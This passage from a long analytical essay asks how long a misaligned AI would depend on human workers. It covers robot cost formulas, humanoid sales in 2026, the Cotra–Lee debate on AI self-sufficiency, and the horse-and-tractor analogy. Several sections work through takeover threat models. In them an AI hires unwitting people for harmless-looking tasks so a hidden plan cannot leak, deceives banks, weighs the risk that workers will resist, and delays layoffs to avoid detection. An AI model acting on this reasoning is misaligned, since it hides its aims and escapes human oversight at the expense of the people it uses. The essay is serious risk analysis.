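Workers have found ways to resist. In 2019 drivers waiting at an airport near Washington all switched off their apps at once to make the system detect a shortage and raise the price. Once it did, they switched them back on. DoorDash couriers ran a campaign called #DeclineNow, in which they agreed to refuse orders that paid less than about $7. In 2020 some Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago hung phones in trees close to a pick-up point, apparently so that the system would register them as the nearest drivers and offer them work first.

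In all these cases, people who had found ways around the system kept working for it. Lindsey Cameron, an organisational researcher who studied ride-hailing for years and drove for a platform herself, argues that getting around the system is part of what keeps people working. Drivers constantly make small choices in the app, such as whether to accept a trip, and they come to feel in control whether they follow its suggestions or evade them.

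The simplest way for workers to resist is to leave. In a study of more than a million Uber drivers in the United States, Cody Cook and colleagues found that about two thirds of new drivers stopped driving within six months. Many had probably only wanted temporary income. Uber can cope with this because new drivers need little training, but a power station can't replace most of its engineers twice a year. An AI that needed skilled people for a long time would have to offer better jobs than these platforms do, or build loyalty some other way.

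### Why wages attract less suspicion than lies

The agent in AISI's test needed the maintainer to believe something false, so one student with the right evidence could ruin its plan. Each new lie also gave Demir something else to check. RentAHuman advertises on its homepage that AIs hire people, so a worker who discovers that an AI has hired her hasn't exposed a secret. She may not care, and if she tells the police, they probably won't see a crime to investigate.

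Her employer may still have a purpose she would hate. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see the description of their task but not what it is for. Someone planning a burglary could pay one person to photograph a building, another to ask about its opening hours and a third to deliver a parcel there. None of them would have to believe anything false, and each task would look ordinary. This weakens the argument that a large conspiracy is bound to leak, because people can't expose a plan they know nothing about.

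Payments leave records, and banks are supposed to find out who owns an account, so an AI trying to stay hidden might have to deceive the bank even if it was honest with its workers. Payment also works less well for jobs that can't be split into tasks that look harmless. An engineer asked for access to a restricted system knows what she is giving away, and she should become more suspicious the more a stranger offers her.

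Wages also suit long-term work better than persuasion does. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people from their contest with human experts, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, most of the AI's effect on opinions had gone. Wages give people a new reason to turn up every payday. People already run power stations for wages, often for companies whose owners they have never met. An AI that controlled such a company could keep them at work for as long as it could afford their wages and had no cheaper way to get the work done.

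## When a robot becomes cheaper than a human worker

For physical work, step 4 of Hinton's argument requires robots that do the work for less than it costs to employ people. A robot's price alone doesn't show whether it meets that requirement. A robot that costs less than a car can still be more expensive than a human worker if it works at half a person's speed and wears out in a few months.

A more useful figure is the robot cost per human-equivalent hour, which is what it costs to have a robot do the work that a person does in one hour:

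cost = ((P ÷ L + M) ÷ H + E) ÷ q

P is the robot's purchase price, L its lifespan in years, M its yearly maintenance cost and H the hours it works per year. E is its energy cost per hour, and q is its hourly output as a share of a person's.

Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $6,000 of maintenance a year. That comes to $16,000 a year. If the robot works 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day, it costs $3.20 an hour, and $0.10 of energy brings that to $3.30. If it does only half as much in an hour as a person, its owner pays $6.60 for the work a person does in an hour.

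If the same robot lasts only three months, the owner has to buy four a year, and the cost rises to about $51. These figures are invented, but they allow a comparison of how much each assumption matters:

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $6.60 |
| The robot lasts six years | $4.60 |
| It costs $15,000 | $4.60 |
| It works as fast as a person | $3.30 |
| It works 2,000 hours a year | $16.20 |
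| It lasts three months | $50.60 |

Making a robot more durable helps most when it would otherwise wear out quickly. Extending its life from three months to three years cuts the cost by $44 per human-equivalent hour, but extending it to six years cuts only another $2. After that, maintenance and speed matter more than how long the robot lasts.

### Rich and poor countries

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also considers a $30,000 robot, and calculates that it could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour, if it works around the clock and gets as much done per hour as the worker. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) The article's slower robot, which also needs maintenance and works fewer hours, would take a little over five months. The owner would lose money if the robot broke down for good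 before then.

Where wages are very low, even a durable robot may be too expensive. In 2023 Bangladesh set the minimum wage for garment workers at 12,500 taka a month, then about $113. For a 48-hour week, that is roughly 55 cents an hour, a twelfth of the cost of the robot that lasts three years. To match that wage, a robot working at half a person's speed could cost no more than about $875 a year for purchase and maintenance. Robots could therefore replace warehouse workers in Ohio many years before they replace garment workers in Dhaka. An AI that could hire people anywhere would compare robots with the cheapest workers who could do the job, so it might keep hiring people for some jobs long after American firms had stopped.

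### What humanoids cost and where they go

Factories have used robot arms for decades, but work designed for human bodies may need humanoids, which have arms, hands and usually legs. AI Frontiers puts the price of the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at around $13,500, and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. AgiBot, the largest maker, took in close to $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, but the average price was probably lower because the revenue presumably includes other products and services. The $30,000 in the example is therefore realistic, and may be rather high.

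Sales are growing fast, though the counts are uncertain. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide between July and September, and more than 38,000 since January (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). For the first half of the year, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists estimates from 19,100 to over 30,000, and the highest covers only Chinese makers. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026).

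Few of these robots do factory work that people used to do. According to Counterpoint figures in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), in the first half of 2026 over 60% went into entertainment, education, research and collecting data to train other robots, and another 19% guided visitors or served customers. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. 东方财富网 reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots in parks, shops and other public places. A robot that dances in a theme park attracts visitors because it is a robot, so its sale doesn't show that robots are cheaper than human dancers.

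### How long does a humanoid last?

Working life is the number in the formula with the least evidence behind it. Because sales have grown quickly, most humanoids now in use are less than two years old, and hardly any can have worked full-time for three years.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, considers durability one of the main obstacles. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. He argues in his conversation with Cotra in Asterisk that nobody will find a robot worth buying if a motor in its elbow fails every week.

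Judging by the formula, this depends on what the repair costs and how long it takes. If the robot in the example needs a $500 repair every week instead of $6,000 of maintenance a year, its cost rises from $6.60 to $14.60 per human-equivalent hour, which is still about half the wage of a worker earning $30 an hour. But if it also spends half its working time waiting for those repairs, the cost reaches $29, and Lee's elbow would be enough to rule the robot out almost everywhere.

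Lee also gives a real example, Starship's delivery robots, which he went to see six years before the conversation. They were simple boxes on wheels that carried lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a combination of repairs, human help and thin profits.

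### What robots can do at the end of 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable model for turning images and instructions into a robot's movements. The company tested it with the robot maker Apptronik at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company hasn't disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. Without the robots' speed, outsiders can't calculate q or tell whether the robots were cheaper than the people who normally do the job.

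The other 4% could also be expensive. Suppose a robot handles 60 parts an hour and gets 4% of them wrong, and a worker on $30 an hour needs five minutes to fix each mistake. That adds $6 to every hour the robot works. At half a person's speed, this is $12 per human-equivalent hour, which raises the total from $6.60 to $18.60. If the robot got only one part in a thousand wrong, mistakes would add 30 cents per human-equivalent hour.

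Results on other tasks vary widely. In DeepMind's tests, the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, a task its predecessor had always failed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time (智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026)).

General-purpose language models can now control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on ten household and light industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1. Each model got five practice rounds per task and could keep only its own notes and code for the ten scored rounds, which were set in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 rounds. In all ten rounds of one task, it fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90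 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Because the test was a simulation, it also couldn't measure wear or the cost of a broken plate.

Tests on real robots have shown very rapid progress. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models by having them control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

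In Asterisk, Cotra suspected that "bad brains", rather than bad bodies, were the main reason humanoids were not very useful. XDOF's results support her, since success more than doubled with a new model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) also supports her. It describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge by its fifth attempt. But a better model can't stop motors from wearing out. Lee also doubts that today's robot hands can match human ones, which have far more touch sensors and let people judge exactly how hard to squeeze.

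The formula leaves out the cost of the computing that controls the robot. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) projects that if robots keep improving as fast as they have since September, the leading system will complete 90% of the most difficult tasks in one major test on real robots within a year, at a cost of about $12 per task. That would pay for 24 minutes of work by a person earning $30 an hour, and most people can fold a shirt in much less time. Computing costs will probably fall, as they have for other uses of AI, but for now the formula should include them alongside energy.

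### Learning curves and growth

Robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that each time the total number of aircraft ever made doubled, the cost of making one fell by roughly the same percentage. Many other industries have since followed this pattern, and for solar panels the fall has been about 20% per doubling. If humanoid robots followed it at the same rate, a $30,000 robot would cost about $9,800 after five doublings and $3,200 after ten.

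In the example, that would only cut the cost from $6.60 to about $3 per human-equivalent hour, because the owner would still pay $6,000 a year for maintenance. Learning curves also describe products that companies already know how to make, so they can't be used to predict when somebody will invent a robot hand as good as a person's.

Even when robots are cheaper than workers, manufacturers still have to build enough of them. If an industry makes 20,000 robots a year and doubles its output every year, it takes about twelve years to reach 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's annual output of cars. That is a 5,000-fold increase, and twelve doublings multiply output by 4,096.

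Starting from about 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, annual output would reach 100 million in eleven years if it doubled every year. If it kept growing fourfold every year, as it did in the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint's count, it would get there in less than six. New industries often grow that fast while they are tiny, but they rarely keep it up once they need a noticeable share of the world's motors and batteries.

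The number of workers robots could replace also depends on how long the robots last. If 100 million were built a year and each lasted three years, 300 million would be at work. Working at half a person's speed for 5,000 hours a year, they would do the work of about 375 million full-time workers, or roughly a tenth of the world's workforce. If each lasted only three months, there would be 25 million at work, enough to replace about 31 million people.

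Cotra and Lee agree that a steady trend would be worth extrapolating, but disagree about whether one has started. Lee thinks that today's humanoids are too far from human abilities to count as a start, and that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. He adds that for most tasks a simpler, cheaper machine can already do 90% of the work, as long as a person puts the box of parts next to it. That person may keep the job for a long time, because a humanoid would have to be cheaper than they are for moving boxes alone.

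### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

A much faster course of events appears in *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought. It starts from AI that can already do all mental work, and describes three phases:

1. People do physical work under an AI's direction. The AI tells each worker exactly what to do, so even beginners can do skilled jobs. Hadshar and Davidson think that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
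2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With present-day physical technology, they estimate, the whole system could double in size about once a year.
3. Extremely small machines build things out of molecules and copy themselves, eventually within days or weeks.

The first two phases closely resemble Hinton's remark about the power stations, though neither requires the AI to have bad goals. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, made a similar prediction years ago in an essay for the Foresight Institute. He reasoned that because computer chips were improving much faster than robot bodies, there might be "a strange period" in which machines replaced office workers while manual workers remained cheaper than humanoids.

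AI-directed labour could also make that period last longer. In the formula, q is a robot's output relative to a person's. If an AI's instructions made a worker twice as productive but didn't improve the robot's output, the robot would do a quarter of a person's work instead of half, and its cost would double to $13.20 per human-equivalent hour. An AI that is very good at directing people therefore has less reason to replace them with robots.

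A tenfold rise in output would also speed up the robot factories. Tenfold is a little over three doublings, so an industry that started at 20,000 robots a year and doubled yearly would reach 100 million about three years sooner. If the doubling time fell to a week, the increase from 20,000 to 100 million would take about twelve weeks. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that would limit it.

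The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots near Mount Fuji since 2001, in a factory that runs without lights because the robots don't need them (IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025)). A quarter of a century later, this has not set off an industrial explosion. Assembly is only one stage of production, and FANUC still needs parts, customers and a reason to build more factories. Hadshar and Davidson's second phase requires robots to do all the other stages too, including mining the ore.

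In the essay, Hadshar and Davidson take the speed at which living things reproduce as a limit on how fast machines could copy themselves. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that evolution doesn't find the best possible design, so biology proves that such speeds are possible but doesn't rule out faster ones. If the reader is right, the last phase could be even quicker than Hadshar and Davidson think.

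The other criticism, which a reader attributed to David Manheim, is more important for AI-directed labour. The essay seems to assume that workers' abilities are normally distributed, like height, with few people very far from the average, but some workers may be many times better than most. This could make the tenfold estimate too low or too high. If an AI could bring everyone up to the level of the best, it would gain more than the essay assumes. But if the best workers owe their results to years of manual practice, clear instructions in an earpiece won't turn a beginner into one of them.

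Lee's doubts about durability and repair apply most to the robot factories. Factories that use much of their output to replace broken robots grow slowly, however cheap each robot is. If each robot lasted three months, a fleet of a million would need four million new ones a year to stay the same size. A factory system can't double every year until its robots last long enough to build more than their own replacements.

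### The same calculation for a misaligned AI

A firm has a reason to replace its workers once a robot can do the same work for less. A misaligned AI would also compare the cost of robots and workers, but it would have other things to consider.

People have some large advantages over robots. Billions of them already exist, so the AI doesn't have to wait twelve years for factories to produce them. A cut finger heals by itself, and workers find their own food and shelter. Until robots are common, an AI in a hurry might be unable to buy as many as it wanted at any price.

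But workers can also refuse an order, tell a journalist what they have seen, or switch off the power. Firms face a mild version of this problem, since their workers may strike or leak documents. A misaligned AI has far more to lose, because people who understood its goals would want to stop it altogether. Its calculation therefore needs an expected cost of resistance, spread over the hours that people work for it:

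cost of resistance per hour = (chance per year that workers stop the AI × what the AI would lose) ÷ hours worked per year

Suppose an AI employs 10,000 people for 2,000 hours a year each, or 20 million hours. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that they find out what it wants and stop it, which would cost it the equivalent of $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, or $25 per hour of work. If the workers earn $30 an hour, they cost the AI $55 an hour. The robots that wear out in three months would be cheaper for it, at $51, although any ordinary firm would keep its workers because they would cost it only $30.

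The AI could also replace workers much later than a firm would, because dismissing 10,000 people attracts attention and could provoke resistance. If the workers suspected nothing and the AI used the durable robots, at $6.60 an hour, switching would save it $468 million a year. But if mass dismissals created a 10% chance that people would investigate and stop it, the expected loss would be $1 billion. If the AI expected that chance to fall to 3% a year later, when people had got used to robots, waiting would reduce the expected loss by $700 million and forgo only $468 million in savings, so the AI would keep paying people it no longer needed.

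Both courses have parallels in the published scenarios. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* waits for months after robots have made people unnecessary, while Sable attacks when it still needs some of them.

Nobody can measure the chance of resistance to an AI that doesn't exist, so the numbers above only show that this chance can change the result in either direction. A real misaligned AI might also consider being stopped far worse than an ordinary financial loss, since it would lose every chance to achieve its goals. Wages would then hardly matter, and the AI would compare the chance that people stop it while they work for it with the chance that they stop it when it lets them go. In that case, a forecast of when robots will become cheaper than workers would be little help in predicting when a misaligned AI would replace them.

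Robots would not remove the risk of people refusing to work, either. For a while, people would still make the robots' chips, mine their metals and repair their joints, and any of them could stop work. If the robots needed human mechanics, the AI could dismiss its builders and drivers but would still depend on the mechanics, who would be much harder to replace.

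## How many people an AI-run economy would still need

A misaligned AI that had dismissed its builders and drivers would still need other people besides mechanics. In their Asterisk conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee mainly discussed how long AI will keep needing human work of any kind.

They were forecasting when AI will become self-sufficient, which by Cotra's definition requires it to maintain and expand itself without any human work. AI that could keep its data centres running but not make more chips would not qualify. An AI could also know how to do all the work and still depend on people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines an AI that could maintain the power grid with robots, in a world where people still do that work. If everyone suddenly died, it might not be able to build the robots before the power failed.

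Like Sable, an AI in that position would have to spare the workers it needed. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, led a team that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. He argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the AI would have to be able to operate without human support, because it would still have work to do after society collapsed. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

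But an AI can depend on people and still rule them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while people still did essential physical work. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep enough people alive to do the work, but no reason to keep the rest alive or to let anyone make decisions.

Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that if all the people in any major sector stopped working today, its output would fall to zero, because tractors don't farm by themselves. She uses "adequacy" for the point where machines could just barely produce something alone, and "supremacy" for the point where output would rise if people stopped working. An AI that killed everyone as soon as it reached adequacy would survive but lose most of its output, so it would have a reason to keep people working for some time after it could survive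 without them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee thinks the chance of it within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mostly software, in which case better AI could use the many thousands of humanoids that companies have already built. Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough, and he also expects the last improvements in software to be slow. Ten years ago, he says, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

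Cotra expects regulation, habits and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption less in the AI industry, by a couple of years at most. Her reason is that AI companies already automate as much of their own work as they can and could take over the work of slower suppliers. Such a short delay is plausible for chip design, but less so for a copper mine or an electricity company, which have other customers and their own regulators.

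The second disagreement is about repairs. Lee concedes that breakdowns would hardly matter if an AI needed only a thousand robots, since it could keep replacing them, but he thinks it would need a great many. Cotra answers that AI might not need such robots at all, because a superintelligence could direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee replies that this might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. Both are guessing how quickly a superintelligence could invent things that people can't, with no past example to settle the question.

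The third disagreement is about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee isn't sure about the profit, since a factory without people would save their wages but might not make chips any faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, which AI companies badly want and which now need scarce experts.

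There is some evidence for both views. Tesla already designs chips and wants to build its own chip factory, but TrendForce reports that observers see its lack of experience in running one as a major obstacle. On the other hand, Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes a system that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses to pass manufacturing knowledge between its factories, so at least some of this knowledge can be transferred. Lee's example also removes everyone at once, whereas an AI that had spent years watching the experts work would have much more than textbooks to start from.

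Finally, Lee points to how many places need someone present. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them, and a mine in Chile needs someone on site. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions from one broad course of training. Lee expects companies to keep pairing simpler machines with people, who would eventually do only the last 1–5% of each job. The number of people needed could therefore stay high even while robots improve quickly.

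### From quartz to a working chip

People are still needed in the supply chain for the chips that AI runs on. Two companies in the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce about 95% of the world's ultra-pure quartz, according to Semiconductor Digest. Chip manufacturers need this quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, though the silicon in most chips comes from other sources.

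Both companies stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. Sibelco's *Progress with Spruce Pine Recovery Activities* reported only minor damage to its plants, but the company could not restart until crews had repaired the power lines. It resumed production on 10 October, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024). Sibelco's employees and contractors also helped to clear and mend the roads. Most of the repair work was outdoors, on ground that the storm had just changed, and the people who did it would not have appeared on a map of the chip industry.

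The next step is to turn silicon into wafers, the thin discs on which factories make chips. According to the American Ceramic Society, manufacturers dip a seed crystal into molten silicon, slowly draw out a large single crystal and slice it. Machines control the temperature and the pulling, but people install and repair those machines.

The wafers then go to a chip factory, or fab. At TSMC's fab in Arizona, about 700 sealed pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks, yet the site still has around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). Equipment engineers maintain the machines, work out why one has failed and fix it, according to a TSMC job advert. Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports that each TSMC plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, which AI helps to manage, and that during the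 pandemic only the equipment engineers had to be on site. An AI could therefore replace the staff who work at screens well before it could replace those who repair the machines by hand.

Making more chips eventually requires more fabs. According to TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. To double its number of chips, an AI would need construction workers for much of that time, unless robots could replace them.

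A finished processor also needs memory chips, packaging, a server and a data centre with cooling and electricity. Technicians replace failed parts, electricians maintain transformers, and power-station staff keep the electricity on. If all these people stopped work, the AI would be affected by some absences much sooner than others. A loss of electricity would stop it at once, except for whatever its batteries and generators could run, but its existing chips would keep working for years without new quartz. Hinton's example of power stations is a good one, because their workers are among those an AI could least do without, even for a week.

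### Cameras and earpieces

Before AI becomes self-sufficient, it might still need human manual labour but not human expertise. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people, who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do.

Lee thinks a society could run on AI-directed labour a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagreed, though he wasn't sure whether the number would be in the millions, the tens of millions or the hundreds of millions.

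Neither of them calculated a figure, but we can make a rough estimate from Lee's idea that people will keep the last 1% of the work. About 3.7 billion people work today. An AI could do without many of their jobs, such as cutting hair, so the table also shows an economy that needs only a tenth as much work.

| Share of the work that machines do | People needed, economy like today's | People needed, a tenth of the work |
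|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37 million | 3.7 million |
| 99.9% | 3.7 million | 370,000 |
| 99.99% | 370,000 | 37,000 |
| 99.999% | 37,000 | 3,700 |

If machines did 99% of the work, Lee's figure of tens of millions of people would be about right for the larger economy. Even in the smaller economy, machines would have to do 99.999% of the work to bring the number down to Cotra's thousands.

Better instructions would further reduce the number of workers needed. Hadshar and Davidson's tenfold estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from more people doing manual work. The first two would let a sixth of the people produce the same output, so five million workers could replace 30 million.

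Some of the workers an AI still needed would spend most of the week waiting for something to break. Suppose its supply chain has 100,000 sites that occasionally need a person. Keeping someone at each site around the clock takes about four people on 40-hour weeks, or roughly 400,000 in total. If each site can wait a day for help, one team of four might cover 20 sites, and 20,000 people would be enough. An AI could keep spare parts and backup machines so that sites can wait for repairs, which would reduce its need for people even without better robots.

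An earpiece also can't supply knowledge that the AI doesn't have. If Lee is right about the unwritten knowledge in fabs, an AI could direct beginners on a building site years before it could direct them inside a chip factory. But every expert who wore one of the cameras would show the AI how to do the job, and the recordings could later help train robots. AI-directed labour might therefore shorten the period in which AI depends on people.

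Lee hopes people would refuse to live like this. Uber's drivers suggest that many would accept it for pay, at least for a while.

### Who could refuse?

The longer an AI depends on human workers, the more of human society it has to keep going. If it needs 30 million people at first and the number falls steadily to zero over ten years, the total is 150 million person-years of work, mostly from people who already have the skills. If the decline takes 50 years, the total is 750 million, and nearly everyone working at the start will have retired by the end. The AI would then need schools, doctors and parents as well as mechanics, and would have to stay on good terms with several generations.

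These people could demand something in return. In April 2026 a one-day walkout at Samsung reportedly cut output during the affected shift by 58% in the business that makes chips for other companies and by 18% in memory chips. Gioino (2026) explains in *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* that this worried AI companies because Samsung is one of only three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory AI systems need. Almost 45,000 workers then threatened to strike for 18 days.

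Samsung's workers didn't have to strike. Union members accepted a deal that reserves 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for bonuses, the news site Quartz (2026) reports. According to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026), more than 60% of the company's workforce could receive about $370,000 each that year. The workers had unusual power because memory was scarce and nobody else could quickly do their jobs.

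*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a limit on what people could gain from being needed. If an AI could produce 40% as much without people as with them, their cooperation accounts for the other 60% of its output, and an AI that cares nothing for people would give up at most 60% of its resources to keep that cooperation. If it could produce 95% as much without them, it would give up at most 5%. It might give up much less if it is the stronger bargainer, though people could also gain leverage from their ability to damage it.

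In Mohseni's model, only those the AI can't replace have power. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. Earpieces could therefore weaken workers long before robots replaced them. A smaller workforce isn't necessarily weaker, though. If an AI needs a million people but can teach any of three billion to do the work, a strike by the million achieves little, whereas 3,000 engineers could stop it if it needs them all and nobody else can do their job.

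Cotra thinks the number of people an AI needs matters most when it becomes very small. Once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might find enough willing helpers or coerce enough people to work for it. With a few hundred loyal helpers, it might not need to deceive its workers.

People could also use their power to favour AIs that treat them well. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that tend to fail together because they share software and data centres. If people restore the helpful ones first, helpful AIs spread. But identifying the helpful AIs takes work, and people benefit even if they don't do it, so they may leave it to others.

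Lo and Zhao also find that as long as AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population weakens the AI too, which stops it from driving people to extinction. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and the protection fades as AI learns to do its own repairs. Workers also have to know there is something to resist. Samsung's staff knew what they wanted from their employer, but the well-paid builders in *AI 2027* don't know they should ask for anything except wages.

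### What would change their minds

Cotra wants to see graphs of how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots companies make. She would push back her forecast for self-sufficient AI if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines of any kind failed to take over more of the work in chip factories and power stations.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially their cost and ease of repair. If their number rose rapidly, that would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for the robots' clumsy hands. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential.

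By that test, the rapid growth in humanoid sales in 2026 supports Cotra's view more than Lee's. But few of those robots work in factories, so it is not yet clear whether they can take over the last 1% of anyone's job.

Cotra most wants someone to go through the whole supply chain and count how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, then repeat the count as automation spreads. She guessed that AI now needs tens of millions of people. Lee agreed, but neither had a count to check the guess against.

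## Whether people would be kept once they are no longer needed

Cotra and Lee tried to guess how many people an AI would need. If that number eventually falls to zero, the AI has no reason of its own to keep anyone, according to step 5 of Hinton's argument. People who worry about this often point to horses, which did essential work for thousands of years and lost nearly all of it within one human lifetime.

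### How tractors replaced horses

The number of horses in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse*, a newsletter by the economist Brian Albrecht. Demand for horses kept rising through the age of railways and steam engines as technology made them more useful, but this did not protect them afterwards.

*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%. The decline sped up, with numbers falling by 44% in the twenty years to 1940, by 46% in the next ten, and by 57% in the last eight.

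Tractors took over the work of horses and mules in stages, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The first petrol tractors, sold from 1902, weighed around ten tonnes. They and their lighter successors ploughed well but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. A farmer who bought one could do without the extra horses he kept for ploughing but still needed the rest. In 1925 International Harvester brought out the Farmall, which was light and high enough to do both jobs, and in 1934 it began selling a smaller tractor that could replace a small farm's only mule. Horses had been eating more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow, so farmers saved a lot by getting rid of them.

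Some horses and mules kept working, mostly on small Southern cotton and tobacco farms whose owners couldn't afford a tractor. Csorba reports that in 1956 two thirds of the farms that still used work animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Almost half of the animals that disappeared from farms that year became pet food.

A reader commenting on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts the American horse population at about 6.65 million, up from a low of 4.5 million in 1959, and suggests that people keep horses because they enjoy riding. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* argues that affection protects horses only because nothing better is available, and that people would keep fewer real horses if they could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride.

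### What people have that horses lacked

The tractor also put millions of farm workers out of a job, but they found work in factories and services. White estimates that without the tractor, the country would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955. Albrecht argues that farmhands could learn another job, whereas horses basically had only one.

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines would replace human workers as they had replaced horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts that this seemed to be coming true when American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, but the rate has generally stayed far below that since. Farmhands replaced by tractors could take factory jobs, which tractors couldn't do. A superintelligence with good robots, however, could do those jobs too, along with any others the workers trained for.

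Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that people, unlike horses, can own capital. Someone without a job can live on rent or dividends. In a passage that DeLong (2015) quotes in *Must-Read*, they add that ownership of capital has always been very uneven, but that people can also vote for policies that protect them. People can also form unions and parties. These large advantages over horses protect people only while whoever holds power respects property and votes.

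### Gaining from trade and still starving

Economists often answer the horse comparison with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose an AI has one robot that can make ten meals or ten shirts an hour, while a person can make four meals or one shirt. Both work eight hours a day, and without trade each spends four hours on meals and four on shirts.

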